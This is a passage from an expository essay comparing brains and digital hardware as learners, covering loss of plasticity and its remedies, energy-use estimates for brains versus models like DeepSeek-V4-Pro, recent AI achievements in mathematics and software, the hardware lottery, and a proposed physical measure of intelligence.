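A system that learns for years has to avoid both catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity, in which it gets worse at learning anything new. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues demonstrated loss of plasticity in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) and published a fuller version in *Nature* in 2024.

Researchers trained a network to tell apart two categories of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, then another two, and so on for thousands of tasks. They tested it only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs could not lower its score. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear network achieves.

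A new network has small random weights, so its units respond to many different features. Training gradually reduces this variety. Some units stop responding to any input. The slope of the error for their weights is then zero, so backpropagation cannot make them respond again. Other units become near-duplicates, and some weights grow so large that further updates hardly affect them.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding fresh units.

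1. The program trains the network as usual.
2. It keeps a running estimate of each hidden unit's usefulness, based on how active the unit is and how strongly it affects the next layer.
3. At regular intervals it picks a few of the least useful units, leaving out any that it replaced recently.
4. It gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the new units do not disturb the output until they have learned something.

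Replacing one unit in 10,000 at each update was enough to prevent the decline. At that rate, a layer of 1,000 units gets a new one every ten updates.

Researchers have also found other remedies. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) starts from the finding that deep networks made only of linear units do not lose plasticity. Its method passes each unit's total through both a sine and a cosine. Where one curve is flat, the other is steep, so the unit can always learn. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites methods that pull weights back towards their starting values or add new weights during training.

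All of these remedies are software, so loss of plasticity is not a property of digital chips. But they do not by themselves prevent forgetting. Most large language models still keep their weights fixed while people use them. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, GPT-6 Astra carried its experience forward as written notes. Brains also lose some plasticity, since adults rarely learn a new language as well as children do.

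### Twenty watts

A brain runs on about 17 to 20 watts, while one high-end graphics card can draw 350. Power is energy per second, so a fair comparison must also include how long a task takes. The table uses 20 watts for the brain and 350 for the card that trained the Atari agents. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion for each token. Each weight used takes about two operations per token when the model runs and six when it trains. For the energy per operation, the table uses 10<sup>−12</sup> joules, Fischer and colleagues' rough figure for graphics processors.

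| Task | Brain | Digital system |
|---|---|---|
| Learning an Atari game from two hours of play | 0.04 kWh | 1.4 to 53 kWh |
| Twenty years of life, or training DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3,500 kWh | 2.7 million kWh |
| Writing 750 words | 0.01 kWh, in half an hour | 0.00003 kWh |

The digital systems use much more energy than the brain to learn, but less to write a short text. The last figure is too low because it counts only arithmetic. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini model used 0.00024 kWh, including cooling and idle machines. That is still about a fortieth of the brain's figure. The advantage can disappear when a model reasons at length. If it wrote 10 million tokens to complete a day's work, the arithmetic alone would use about 0.27 kWh, compared with 0.16 kWh for a brain over eight hours.

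The training figure leaves out cooling, moving data, failed experiments and making the chips, so the true total is probably several times higher. The brain's figure leaves out the rest of the body, which uses about four times as much energy at rest, as well as the work of parents and teachers and the evolution that shaped the brain. One training run can also serve many users, while a person's upbringing mostly educates one person. If 100 million people used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each person's share of the 2.7 million kWh would be 0.027 kWh, enough to power a brain for about 80 minutes.

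The evidence for a hardware advantage is strongest for energy use. In the Loihi 2 experiment, moving essentially the same algorithm to a different chip changed energy use by a factor of up to 183, while changing the algorithm on the graphics processor changed it by a factor of only about two. But software can also save a lot. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its weights at a time, which avoids about 97% of the arithmetic that using all of them would take.

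### Predictions about digital machines

Digital systems now do work that many people thought would need something closer to a brain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. In November 2026 it reported that this time, measured mostly on software tasks, had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

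The same month, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A human brain contributed, since Alpöge guided the approach, but by his account Claude was far ahead by the end.

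Predictions that classical digital hardware could not reach high-level reasoning have therefore failed, at least for mathematics and software. This proof does not strictly refute Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem, because a program could always, in principle, have found it by listing every possible derivation. The achievement was finding it in a practical amount of time. But the proof does make it harder to believe that deep mathematical research needs an uncomputable process in the brain.

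Chirimuuta's prediction is also still open, because it concerns machines that have all human capacities and work roughly as the brain does. The achievements of digital systems do not show that digital hardware is the best material for a learner, because another kind of hardware might produce the same abilities with less energy or data.

### The hardware lottery

Digital hardware has had far more investment than its rivals. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had worked out most of the main ideas of deep learning by the end of the 1980s, but the method became dominant only after 2012, when they began running it on graphics processors designed for video games. In 2012 Google researchers trained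 a network with a billion weights on 16,000 processor cores, and a year later another team trained one of that size on three machines with graphics processors.

In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google reported that capsule networks, an alternative design that Hinton had helped to develop, ran poorly on chips built for standard networks. Spiking networks may have a similar handicap, because they send signals only occasionally and graphics processors are fastest at large, regular calculations. If a brain-like algorithm does badly on a graphics processor, the cause may be the poor match between them rather than a flaw in the algorithm.

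This complicates the test of changing only the program. An algorithm and its hardware can work well together even if each works poorly with alternatives, so a full comparison would run every algorithm on every kind of hardware. What digital machines have achieved still stands, since a proof is valid however much money went into finding it. But the lottery is a reason not to assume that less developed hardware could never do as well.

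### Intelligence as work per unit of information

Such different systems would be easier to compare with a measure of intelligence that did not refer to any particular material. In *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, Fagan (2026) proposes dividing the useful physical effect of a system's actions by the information it processes irreversibly.

1. The observer draws a boundary around the system and chooses a goal.
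2. The observer works out how much physical change the system's actions cause in its surroundings, and subtracts what would have happened if the system had been passive.
3. The part of this change that serves the goal counts as useful work.
4. The observer estimates how much information the system has processed irreversibly, in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.
5. Intelligence is the useful work divided by the number of nats.

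The fourth step depends on physical fluctuations. Heat jostles small systems, so they sometimes run backwards. Suppose a molecular device moves forwards 90% of the time and backwards 10%. A film of it would look different in reverse, and the standard measure of that difference is (0.9 − 0.1) × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76 nats per move. If both directions were equally likely, the measure would be zero. By an extended form of Landauer's limit, a device with this asymmetry must release at least 7 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules of heat per move at room temperature.

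On this theory, any material could be intelligent, and some materials could be more intelligent than others because they waste less. But the measure may give high scores to the wrong things. A simple switch that starts a factory causes a great deal of work while processing almost no information, and a mathematician's proof may cause little physical work beyond putting ink on paper. The switch would score higher unless the choice of goal excluded it, and then we would be making much of the judgement about intelligence when we chose the goal.

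To test the theory, researchers would have to fix the boundary, the goal and the level of detail before measuring anything. The level of detail matters because modern computers run far above Landauer's limit. If researchers inferred the irreversible information from a chip's heat, they could get a figure about a billion times higher than if they counted only the bits it erased.

The researchers could then give the same task to a neural culture, a neuromorphic chip and an ordinary processor, and check whether the scores predicted something outside the definition, such as how quickly each learner adapted to a new task. If devices that cannot learn often scored higher than those that adapt, the score would not be a measure of adaptive intelligence. Living tissue would be the hardest to measure because electrodes record only some of its activity, and a partial record can make a process look more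 reversible than it is.
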